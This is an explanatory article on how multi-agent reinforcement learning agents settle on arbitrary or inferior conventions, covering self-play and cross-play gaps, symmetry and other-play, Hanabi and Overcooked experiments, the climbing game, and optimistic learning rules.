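# How learning agents get stuck in poor conventions, and whether other-play and equivariance help

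## What is a convention between learning agents, and how can it fail?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Agents that learn as a team usually develop conventions, which are habits that work only because their teammates share them. Examples include which way to step aside in a corridor and which signal stands for which message. Two teams that train separately can develop different conventions that work very well within each team but fail when a member of one has to work with a member of the other.

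The term comes from philosophy. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis called a regularity in a group's behaviour a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. One of his examples is which side of the road to drive on. A driver cares little whether she keeps left or right, as long as oncoming drivers do the same. His fuller definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), adds that another regularity would have worked if everyone had followed it instead, which makes conventions arbitrary.

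Software agents may not have expectations or preferences in Lewis's sense, so researchers keep only the game-theoretic part of his idea. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) treats a convention as one of several equilibria of a coordination game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

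### The team task

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has seen and done so far. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent on the team. After every step, the environment gives all the agents the same numerical reward, so no agent can gain at a teammate's expense.

The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is decentralised because each agent chooses its own actions, partially observable because each agent sees only part of the situation, and Markov because what happens next depends only on the present state and the agents' actions.

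In symbols, a Dec-POMDP has $n$ agents, a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, and for each agent $i$ a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^i$ and a set of observations $\mathcal{O}^i$. A distribution $b_0$ supplies the starting state. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$ and agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i_t$ of it. The agent's history is then

$$\tau^i_t = (o^i_0, a^i_0, \ldots, a^i_{t-1}, o^i_t),$$

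and it picks action $a^i_t$ with probability $\pi^i(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)$, where $\pi^i$ is its policy. The agents' actions together form the joint action $a_t$. The environment moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the whole team receives the reward $r_{t+1} = R(s_{t+1}, s_t, a_t)$. After $T$ steps the episode ends. The value of a joint policy $\pi = (\pi^1, \ldots, \pi^n)$ is its expected return,

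$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Each $\pi^i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own history. If one agent knows something that another needs, it has to communicate this through an action whose effects the other can observe, and the other has to respond correctly. Much of what agents learn as conventions consists of such signals and responses.

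### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or with a fixed set of partners, and the learning algorithm adjusts all their policies to raise $J(\pi)$. The trained team's self-play score is its average return when its members play together.

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In these games, one side's gain is the other's loss. When such a game has two players, its equilibria are interchangeable, so a player can use its strategy from any of them without doing worse. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that team games lack this property. How well a policy does in a team game depends on what the teammates do, so a high self-play score doesn't guarantee a high score with other teammates.

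Cross-play supplies the missing test. Take two joint policies for a two-player task, $\pi_A = (\pi_A^1, \pi_A^2)$ from one training run and $\pi_B = (\pi_B^1, \pi_B^2)$ from another, where the superscript gives the seat at the table. Their cross-play return is

$$J_{\mathrm{XP}}(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right].$$

The formula averages over both seatings because the seats may differ, for instance in who moves first. The SP-XP gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. A large gap suggests that the agents rely on conventions that their cross-play partners don't share.

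The runs in such a test usually share all their code and settings and differ only in the seed, the number that fixes the randomness of training. They stand in for agents from different makers because they are easier to get. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) argues that if two runs of one method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with agents from another method, let alone with people. The paper set the goal of most of this research, zero-shot coordination, which means that independently trained agents should work together the first time they meet, having agreed at most on a training method.

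Self-play can fail this test even on a very simple task. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that must avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Each self-play run settles on one of the two swerves at random. Robots from the same run therefore never crash, but robots from different runs crash half the time, even though they could all have slowed down instead.

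### Two good conventions that do not mix

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) includes a game that quantifies the robots' problem. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, only once, and both receive the payoff in the cell for that pair of actions.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
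|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent plays 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent plays 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team that trains together can reach the maximum of 2 in two ways: both always play action 1, or both always play action 2. Pair an agent from a team of the first kind with an agent from a team of the second, and the payoff is −2 in either seating. Nothing in the game favours one convention over the other, so over many runs about half the teams should land on each. Two agents drawn at random from that population match half the time, and their average payoff is

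$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 0.$$

Action 3 gives a reward of 1 whatever the partner does. A population that always plays it scores 1 in both self-play and cross-play, so the gap between the two is zero. The population with split conventions scores 2 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. Self-play training still avoids action 3, because any one team would score 1 with it instead of 2.

An agent should risk action 1 only if its partner is likely enough to play it too. If the partner plays action 1 with probability $p$ and action 2 otherwise, action 1 has an expected payoff of $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$, which beats the guaranteed payoff of 1 only if $p$ is above three quarters. Within a trained team $p$ is 1, but between agents from separate runs it is one half, so the guaranteed payoff is better. Lewis likewise pointed out that how much confidence people need in others before doing their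 own part depends on the payoffs.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's general definition, two conventions $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are incompatible if the mixture, in which one player follows $\pi$ and the rest follow $\pi'$, is not an equilibrium. The two conventions in the payoff game are incompatible, since either player in a mixed pair could turn −2 into 2 by switching. The definition also fits larger tasks. In one of their experiments, ten agents had to reach goals on a grid of roads while each saw only its own neighbourhood. Two conventions emerged across training runs, differing in which side of the road the agents drove on. Agents earned high rewards with their training partners and lower ones with partners from runs that had settled on the other side.

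A group can also get stuck in a convention that is worse for it than another it could have adopted, a failure that is easy to confuse with incompatibility. In Lewis's example, hunters each catch rabbits and eat badly. Together they could catch a stag and eat well, but no hunter gains by going after the stag alone. Cross-play cannot detect this failure, because agents from different runs work together without trouble if every run settled on the same poor convention.

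### Symmetry

The first two actions in the payoff game are interchangeable, because swapping their names for both players leaves the table unchanged. A relabelling of this kind is a symmetry of the task. Hu and colleagues give the more physical example of a robot moving in a room with its goal at the centre. If we mirror the room from left to right and swap the commands "left" and "right", the robot faces the same problem as before.

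Formally, a symmetry $\phi$ maps states to states, actions to actions and observations to observations, one to one, in such a way that

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\phi(s'), \phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s', s, a),$$

with matching conditions on the observations and the starting state. It also turns any policy into a relabelled policy, $\phi(\pi^i)(a \mid \tau) = \pi^i(\phi^{-1}(a) \mid \phi^{-1}(\tau))$. A joint policy that every symmetry of the task leaves unchanged is equivariant. Any other joint policy breaks symmetry: it treats equivalent options differently.

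In the payoff game, swapping actions 1 and 2 turns "always play 1" into "always play 2", so both policies break the symmetry. "Always play 3" stays the same, so it is equivariant. Tossing a fair coin between actions 1 and 2 is also equivariant, but it earns an average of 0 when both players do it, so a policy can respect the symmetry and still play badly. A team that will always play together earns 2 instead of 1 by breaking the symmetry. Symmetry breaking becomes a problem when separate runs do it in different ways. Other-play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, guards against this by training each agent with randomly relabelled versions of itself.

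### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the evidence on conventions comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that Bard and colleagues proposed as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds four or five cards and can see everyone's hand except their own.

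On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. The team starts with eight information tokens, and each hint uses one. Discarding a card or completing a stack regains a token. A player may play a card without knowing what it is, but if it does not fit on a stack, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out.

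The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. In many papers the team keeps its points instead, as it did in Hu and colleagues' games with people, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

A team has too few hints to spell everything out. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, while 25 cards have to reach the stacks and each has both a colour and a rank. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Players can work out some of this extra meaning by reasoning. For example, a player who learns that one of their cards is red may infer that it is playable, since there would be little other reason to mention it. Other meanings are pure convention. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll,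 Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would understand at once.

Swapping any two colours in Hanabi, such as red and blue, on every card and in every hint leaves the game unchanged. The ranks are not interchangeable, because the stacks must run upwards from 1. There are 120 ways to permute the five colours, so a private code that gives each colour its own meaning has many equally good variants. Hu and colleagues found a pair of separately trained agents in which one hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, but the partner read the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

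Misreadings like this can ruin a game between agents that play almost perfectly with their own partners. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with the standard algorithm independent PPO and a low entropy coefficient, so training did little to keep the agents' choices random. In two-player Hanabi, the agents averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With four players, they averaged 24.59 and 0.31.

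The other common test is Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then plate the soup and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The five standard layouts range from a cramped room, where the cooks must keep out of each other's way, to a kitchen where the cooks do better by passing onions across a counter.

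An SP-XP gap in either game is evidence of incompatible conventions, but it has other possible causes. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that some runs may have trained badly, and that some agents may fail in any situation they did not meet in training. They built a toy game to isolate the second cause. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so her partner Bob can guess correctly without any agreed convention. Ten pairs trained in self-play still did well together but failed with one another's partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs its own Alice had lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

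## How does self-play settle on an arbitrary convention?

Self-play usually settles firmly on one of two conventions even when both earn the same reward. A small game shows how this happens. Two agents simultaneously choose action 1 or action 2, and both receive +1 if their choices match and −1 if they don't. This is the earlier three-action payoff game without its safe option and with the payoffs halved.

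### How a small lean grows

Each agent's policy in this game is a single number, its logit. The first agent has logit $x$ and the second has logit $y$. The logistic function turns these into the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the agents pick action 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}.$$

A logit of 0 gives both actions equal probability, a positive logit favours action 1, and a negative logit favours action 2. Forkel and colleagues analyse the same kind of policy with one logit per action. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so one number is enough.

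The expected reward is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch:

$$J = pq + (1-p)(1-q) - p(1-q) - (1-p)q = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Policy-gradient learning moves each logit in the direction that raises $J$, at a speed equal to the slope of $J$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $x$ is $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$x' = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad y' = 2q(1-q)(2p-1),$$

where the prime means the rate of change over training time. The factor $2q-1$ is positive when the second agent leans towards action 1 and negative when it leans towards action 2. The first agent's logit therefore moves towards whichever action the second agent currently favours, and the second agent's logit follows the first in the same way.

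Near indifference, $p(1-p)$ is close to $\tfrac14$ and $2q-1$ is close to $y/2$, so the equations simplify to

$$x' = \frac{y}{4}, \qquad y' = \frac{x}{4}.$$

Adding and subtracting them gives

$$(x+y)' = \frac{x+y}{4}, \qquad (x-y)' = -\frac{x-y}{4}.$$

The sum of the agents' logits grows as $e^{t/4}$ and their difference shrinks as $e^{-t/4}$. Every four units of training time, the sum grows by a factor of about 2.7 and the difference shrinks by the same factor. The agents therefore come to agree as they both move away from indifference.

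The sign of the sum at the start decides which way they go. This holds for the full equations as well as for the approximation. If $y = -x$, the full equations give $y' = -x'$, so a sum of zero stays at zero. No run can cross that line, so a sum that starts positive stays positive and leads to action 1, while a negative one leads to action 2. (An entropy bonus would add a pull back towards indifference, and a strong enough one would stop the sum from growing.)

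### One run and its mirror image

Suppose the first agent starts with a logit of 0.10 and the second with −0.06. They lean in opposite directions, and their logits sum to 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of training time is about ten updates. The full equations give the following run.

| Training time | $x$ | $y$ | First agent picks action 1 | Second agent picks action 1 | Expected reward |
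|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 52.5% | 48.5% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 52.1% | 50.6% | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 59.8% | 59.6% | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0.47 |
| 40 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 0.90 |

The first agent leans more strongly than the second, so the second switches to the first agent's side just before time 3. The reward hardly changes until about time 12, by which point the agents already agree on a direction, and then it rises quickly.

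A second run starts with logits of −0.10 and 0.06. Every logit has the opposite sign from the first run at every moment, and the agents end up picking action 2 about 97% of the time. The expected reward follows the same curve as in the first run, so nobody could use the training scores to tell the two runs apart. But if an agent from one run plays with an agent from the other at time 40, their expected reward is −0.90.

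A smaller change would also have reversed the outcome. If the first agent still starts at 0.10 but the second starts at −0.14, the sum is −0.04 and the pair ends up on action 2. With this change, the second agent picks action 1 in 46.5% of games at the start, only slightly less than the original 48.5%.

Such accidents can come from the random numbers that set a network's first weights or from chance during play. If both logits are exactly 0, the exact gradient is zero, and agents that followed it would never change. But agents estimate the gradient from the games they play. The simplest estimator, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. If both logits start at 0, a mismatch moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions, which leaves their sum at zero. The first match moves both logits toward the action the agents happened to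 share, which gives that action an early advantage. Chance can still reverse a small lean toward that action, but this becomes less likely as the lean grows.

The convention also becomes slower to undo. At time 40 the factor $p(1-p)$ has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.026. If the second agent switched permanently to action 2, the first agent's logit would at first move towards that action about a tenth as fast as it would have from indifference.

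### Situations that training never reaches

In a task with many steps, a convention also determines which situations the agents meet. For a policy with a separate logit $\theta(a \mid \tau)$ for each action $a$ after each history $\tau$, the slope of the return is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a \mid \tau)} = \gamma^t \, P_\pi(\tau)\, \pi(a \mid \tau)\,\big[Q_\pi(\tau, a) - V_\pi(\tau)\big].$$

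Here $P_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the team's play produces the history $\tau$, which ends at step $t$. The bracket compares the expected return after action $a$ with the average over all the agent's actions. If the team never produces $\tau$, the slope is zero however bad the agent's reply would be, so the logit keeps its random starting value. In a neural network, the reply instead depends on what the network learned from other histories.

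*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a gridworld in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn a reward by standing on different green cells, one above them and one below. Each agent can see the other move, so it could watch where its partner goes and take the other cell. Agents trained in self-play still fail with partners from other runs, because their own partner always went the same way and they never practised yielding. Jha and colleagues then trained agents in self-play with random starting positions and goals. With new partners on a layout held out of training, these agents scored 0.931, where a perfect responder would score 0.955.

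Gessler and colleagues played Overcooked with some published agents. When a person put plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they could still have carried out every step needed to make soup.

To measure how much of the SP-XP gap comes from such unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with extra starting states. They paired the agents in the second group with one another, saved every tenth state from their games, and started later training episodes from those states. They repeated the collection ten times during training. No agent trained with a partner from another run.

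In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193 and the gap fell from 61 points to 8. The gap fell from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. In the other two kitchens it was already no more than 2 points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests how well agents handle unfamiliar states. The Forced Coordination result fits that conclusion well, but more than half of the gap remained in Coordination Ring, so incompatible habits may still matter there. The procedure also requires games between the same agents that are supposed to be strangers, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

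Extra starting states help much less when agents have to agree on a code, because practice in more situations doesn't teach an agent what another team's signals mean. In one of the kitchens that Gessler and colleagues built for OvercookedV2, only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other but incurs a penalty, or can signal without a penalty, for example by putting a certain ingredient on the counter. Self-play favours the penalty-free signals, whose meanings are arbitrary. In the larger version of this kitchen, ordinary self-play agents averaged 164 with their own partners and −12 with partners from other runs. With extra starting states, the averages were 165 and −16.

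Some conventions don't depend on the situation. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) tests this with a four-agent game. On each step, every agent picks an action and predicts the other three agents' actions, and all four share a reward for accurate predictions. Normally each agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions. These agents scored between 9.6 and 10, but agents that saw nothing still scored about 9. All of them had settled into fixed patterns of action, so their partners could predict them without observing them.

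Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with programs that cycled through the actions from a random starting point. Scores fell to between 4 and 5 for both sighted and blind agents. Some loss was inevitable, because an agent can only guess such a program's first move. But better play was possible: agents with memory and the same kind of network learned to predict the programs when they trained alongside them from the beginning. The first group had not learned to do this because their training partners never made it necessary.

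*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) suggests that self-play can make an agent a worse partner for strangers than it was before training. Luo and Li trained agents with MAPPO, a standard policy-gradient method for teams, in Overcooked's smallest kitchen. The agents scored 18.49 with their own partners and 2.99 with ten unfamiliar ones, which was 9.81 points lower than the untrained networks had scored with the same ten. The agents and their unfamiliar partners blocked or bumped into each other on 28% of time steps, up from about 10% before training. But one soup is worth 20 points, so these agents had barely learned to cook. In the same kitchen, Gessler and colleagues' agents scored 259 with their own partners and 257 with others, so the harm that Luo and Li found may occur only early in training.

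### Clashing codes in Hanabi

The best-known demonstration of incompatible conventions is from 2020, when Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents to play two-player Hanabi, using three seeds for each of four network designs. They trained the agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play. Leaving out the worst agent raised the cross-play average only to 3.02.

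The size of this collapse depended on details of training that hardly affected self-play. Hu and colleagues trained another set of agents with the extra task of predicting whether a card was playable, safe to discard or neither for certain. These agents averaged 24.09 in self-play, almost the same as before, but 17.65 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues think the extra task made the agents rely more on what hints literally show. Adding other-play also raised cross-play scores. They also tested an agent from the earlier work that introduced SAD, which averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. They had picked that agent for its good cross-play, but its score still suggests that the differences in network design account for some of the collapse to 2.52.

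To see what the hints meant, Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 self-play games for each of several agents and counted how often each response followed each hint. They then compared the agent that did best in cross-play with its worst partner. This comparison showed that, in the earlier example of a misread hint from the SAD pair, hinting the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other. The counts average over all the situations in a game, so they show only roughly what each hint means to an agent.

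The two-action game suggests how such a code can begin. Early in training, a player may happen to discard its first card after a certain hint, and the discard may help. Learning then makes the hint more likely in similar positions and the discard more likely after the hint. Each tendency strengthens the other, as $x$ and $y$ do. A player with five cards has ten possible moves in response to a hint, because it can play or discard any one of them. If each of the five colour hints signals a different move, there are $10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 = 30{,}240$ possible codes, so two runs are unlikely to arrive at the same one.

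Cross-play scores show that agents' conventions clash, but not where in the game the agents use them. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measure this more directly in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. For each card played, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtract the actual failure rate. A positive difference suggests that players get information from conventions, although the difference is also positive when a partner chooses to hint playable cards.

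Fukushima and Puphal applied the measure to agents trained with off-belief learning, a method whose first level learns to read hints only literally and whose later levels can read more into them. The difference was 1.57 percentage points at level 1 and 21.68 at level 5. At level 5, it was 40.3 percentage points just after a colour hint and 11.9 just after a rank hint. They also stopped the level 5 agents from using particular kinds of play. Blocking one kind lowered the score only slightly, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each separately added up to 0.77. The agents' conventions therefore work partly as a system, in which one signal can take over from another.

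### Why two-player zero-sum games mostly escape the problem

The matching game becomes zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, if the second agent earns −1 for a match and +1 for a mismatch. Near indifference, the learning equations are then

$$x' = \frac{y}{4}, \qquad y' = -\frac{x}{4}.$$

The first agent still moves towards the second agent's favourite action, but the second now moves away from the first's. The quantity $x^2 + y^2$ stays constant, so the logits circle the point where both agents are indifferent, and neither agent's preference reinforces itself. The game's only equilibrium is for both agents to choose at random with even odds. Simple gradient learning doesn't settle there on its own, but it also doesn't lead separate runs to settle on different conventions.

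Other zero-sum games have several equilibria, and separate runs may find different ones. The lecture notes *Strategic Equilibrium* give a short proof that this does no harm. Let $u(a,b)$ be the payoff to the first player, who wants it high, while the second player wants it low. Suppose that $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(a,b) \le u(a,b') \le u(a',b') \le u(a',b) \le u(a,b).$$

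The first inequality holds because $b$ is the second player's best reply to $a$, so switching to $b'$ cannot lower the payoff. The second holds because $a'$ is the first player's best reply to $b'$. The other two hold in the same way, because $b'$ is a best reply to $a'$ and $a$ is a best reply to $b$. Since the chain ends where it began, all four payoffs are equal. A player who uses its strategy from one equilibrium against an opponent who uses the other therefore gets the payoff it expected.

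In a team game, the second player also wants a high payoff, so the first inequality reverses and the chain of inequalities no longer holds. For example, if both players pick action 1 in $(a,b)$ and action 2 in $(a',b')$, then $u(a,b) = u(a',b') = 1$, but $u(a,b') = u(a',b) = -1$.

The guarantee has limits. Treutlein and colleagues note that optimal policies are interchangeable at least against optimal opponents. Against a weak opponent, one equilibrium strategy may win more than another, although neither does worse than the value of the game. The proof also assumes that training has found an equilibrium, but it may not have if some of the agent's replies are untrained.

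Competition also helps with those untrained replies. Jha and colleagues point out that in zero-sum self-play each side keeps earning rewards for exploiting the other's weaknesses. If an agent responds badly to some move, its opponent gains by making that move, so the agent gets practice against it. Teammates who have found a good convention lose reward by leaving it, so nothing in their training pushes them to try the moves a stranger might make.

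## Why can a group stay with a convention that is worse than another?

Lewis's rabbit hunters are an example of lock-in, in which a group stays with a worse convention because no single member gains by leaving it. Learning agents can get stuck in the same way, even when they train as one team and share every reward.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the standard example, the climbing game. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the pair of actions they chose.

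| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B plays b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B plays b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents don't know the table and have to learn from the rewards they get. They use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly picks the actions with the highest estimates. At the start both choose almost at random, so each estimate moves towards the action's average over everything the partner might do. For agent A, those averages are

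$$a_0: \frac{11-30+0}{3} \approx -6.3, \qquad a_1: \frac{-30+7+0}{3} \approx -7.7, \qquad a_2: \frac{0+6+5}{3} \approx 3.7.$$

Agent B's average payoffs are about −6.3 for b0, −5.7 for b1 and 1.7 for b2. The agents get the best outcome only if they play a0 and b0 together, but b0 has the lowest average of B's actions and a0 has nearly the lowest of A's. Both agents therefore start with their third actions, a2 and b2, and earn 5.

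They move on from there. While A plays a2, B can earn 6 by switching to b1, and A can then earn 7 by moving to a1. Now neither can gain by switching alone, and the payoff drops to −30 if only A tries a0 or only B tries b0. Claus and Boutilier's agents followed this path over about 2,500 interactions and remained at 7.

To escape, an agent would have to be confident that its partner was switching too. Suppose B plays b0 with probability $p$ and b1 otherwise. Then a0 has an expected payoff of $41p - 30$, while the cautious a2 has $6 - 6p$, so a0 is A's best choice only if $p$ is above about 77%. If B only occasionally experiments with b0, $p$ stays far below that threshold. Q-learners also usually explore less as training goes on, so they become less likely to experiment together for long.

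Researchers call the underlying mistake relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent prefers an action that does acceptably with many partner actions to one that does best with the right partner action. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it in another of Claus and Boutilier's games, the penalty game. Both agents get 10 if they both play their first action or both play their third, but they get a penalty $k$ if one plays the first and the other plays the third. They get 2 if both play their second action, and 0 for every other combination. With a partner who chooses at random, the first and third actions each average $(10+k)/3$ and the second averages $2/3$, so the second looks better whenever $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of several penalties between 0 and −100 and found that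 harsher penalties made the agents less likely to reach 10.

Giving agents more information does not solve the problem by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that could see each other's actions and learned a separate value for every pair of actions. These agents could learn that the pair worth 11 existed, but they still weighted each payoff by how often their partner had chosen the matching action, so they performed much like agents without this information. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about a common modern design, in which a critic network receives all the agents' actions during training and scores them. In the climbing game, this critic gives each agent the same expected policy gradient as a critic that receives only that agent's own action. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game as a test because many algorithms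 settle for a safer equilibrium or fail to stabilise at the best one.

### Learning to discount a partner's mistakes

Claus and Boutilier's remedy was to make exploration more optimistic. They tried three versions in the penalty game with $k = -10$, using agents that could see each other's actions. The simplest version valued each action by the best payoff it could bring if the partner cooperated. It did badly because the two ways to earn 10 looked equally good and the agents failed to coordinate on one. The second version multiplied that best payoff by the estimated probability that the partner would play the matching action, and it reached 10 every time. The third averaged the best payoff with the ordinary expected payoff. It also reached 10 every time, and it lost less reward along the way. Ordinary exploration sometimes ended at 10 and sometimes at 2. Claus and Boutilier called these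 experiments preliminary.

Two later methods, hysteretic learning and lenient learning, work for agents that see only their own rewards. A hysteretic learner raises its estimates faster than it lowers them. If $Q$ is its estimate for an action and it receives reward $r$, it updates

$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q + \alpha\,(r-Q) & \text{if } r \ge Q,\\ Q + \beta\,(r-Q) & \text{if } r < Q, \end{cases} \qquad \beta < \alpha.$$

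Against a random partner, the estimate settles near the value at which the upward and downward pulls balance. For a0, the reward of 11 pulls the estimate up while −30 and 0 pull it down, so

$$\alpha(11 - Q) = \beta\big[(Q+30) + Q\big], \qquad Q = \frac{11 - 30\beta/\alpha}{1 + 2\beta/\alpha}.$$

If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, this gives 6.67. Lenient learners get a similar effect by ignoring many low rewards. A simple lenient learner tries an action three times and keeps only the best result. Both rules reverse the ranking that misled the ordinary learners.

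| Action | Possible rewards | Ordinary average | Hysteretic estimate ($\beta = \alpha/10$) | Average best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11, −30, 0 | −6.33 | 6.67 | 6.63 |
| a1 | −30, 7, 0 | −7.67 | 3.33 | 3.81 |
| a2 | 0, 6, 5 | 3.67 | 5.42 | 5.52 |
| b0 | 11, −30, 0 | −6.33 | 6.67 | 6.63 |
| b1 | −30, 7, 6 | −5.67 | 4.76 | 5.37 |
| b2 | 0, 0, 5 | 1.67 | 4.17 | 3.52 |

Both agents now start out favouring the actions that lead to 11, and each agent's estimate rises further as the other plays its action more often. This depends on how optimistic the agents are. Agent A prefers a0 to a2 only if $\beta$ is less than a seventh of $\alpha$, and if it kept the better of two results instead of the best of three, it would still prefer a2.

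*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains both methods as replacing the average over a partner's behaviour with something closer to the maximum. This works when low rewards come from a partner who is still learning and may improve, but it misleads an agent when they come from chance. If an action gives a reward of 12 or −12 on a coin toss, whatever the partner does, the hysteretic learner above would value it at about 9.8, although its average reward is 0, and would prefer it to a certain reward of 9. Lenient learners reduce this danger by ignoring fewer low rewards as training continues and the partner's behaviour becomes steadier.

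An agent's attitude to risk can also determine which convention it learns. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained pairs of agents on a repeated stag hunt, a game version of Lewis's example. Two stag hunters earn 4 each, and two hare hunters earn 2 each. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag, with team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare, with returns near 20. But when the experimenters made the partner's behaviour noisy, the stag hunters lost much more of their reward. Lower risk aversion can therefore get a team out of an inferior convention, but it also makes the team more vulnerable to an unreliable partner.

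### How errors move a population

In a larger group, no single pair has to find the better convention together. Game theorists have asked whether occasional mistakes would eventually move a whole population from one convention to another. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models players who choose the best reply to an incomplete record of what others did before, and who sometimes make mistakes. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied a finite population in which more successful strategies spread but random mutations continue to occur. In both models, as mistakes or mutations become very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable.

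Suppose ten agents each choose convention A or B every round. Each agent's payoff depends on the share of the group that makes the same choice. A match on A is worth 4, a match on B is worth 3, and a mismatch is worth 0. Each agent picks the best reply to the previous round's shares, but independently makes the other choice by mistake 5% of the time.

If a fraction $x$ of the group chose A last time, A is expected to pay $4x$ and B is expected to pay $3(1-x)$. A is the better choice when $x$ is above $3/7$, or about 43%. A group that follows B will therefore switch if at least five agents err in the same round. To leave A, at least six must err at once. The probabilities are

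$$P(\text{leave B}) = \sum_{j=5}^{10}\binom{10}{j}(0.05)^j(0.95)^{10-j} \approx 6.4\times10^{-5},$$

$$P(\text{leave A}) = \sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}(0.05)^j(0.95)^{10-j} \approx 2.8\times10^{-6}.$$

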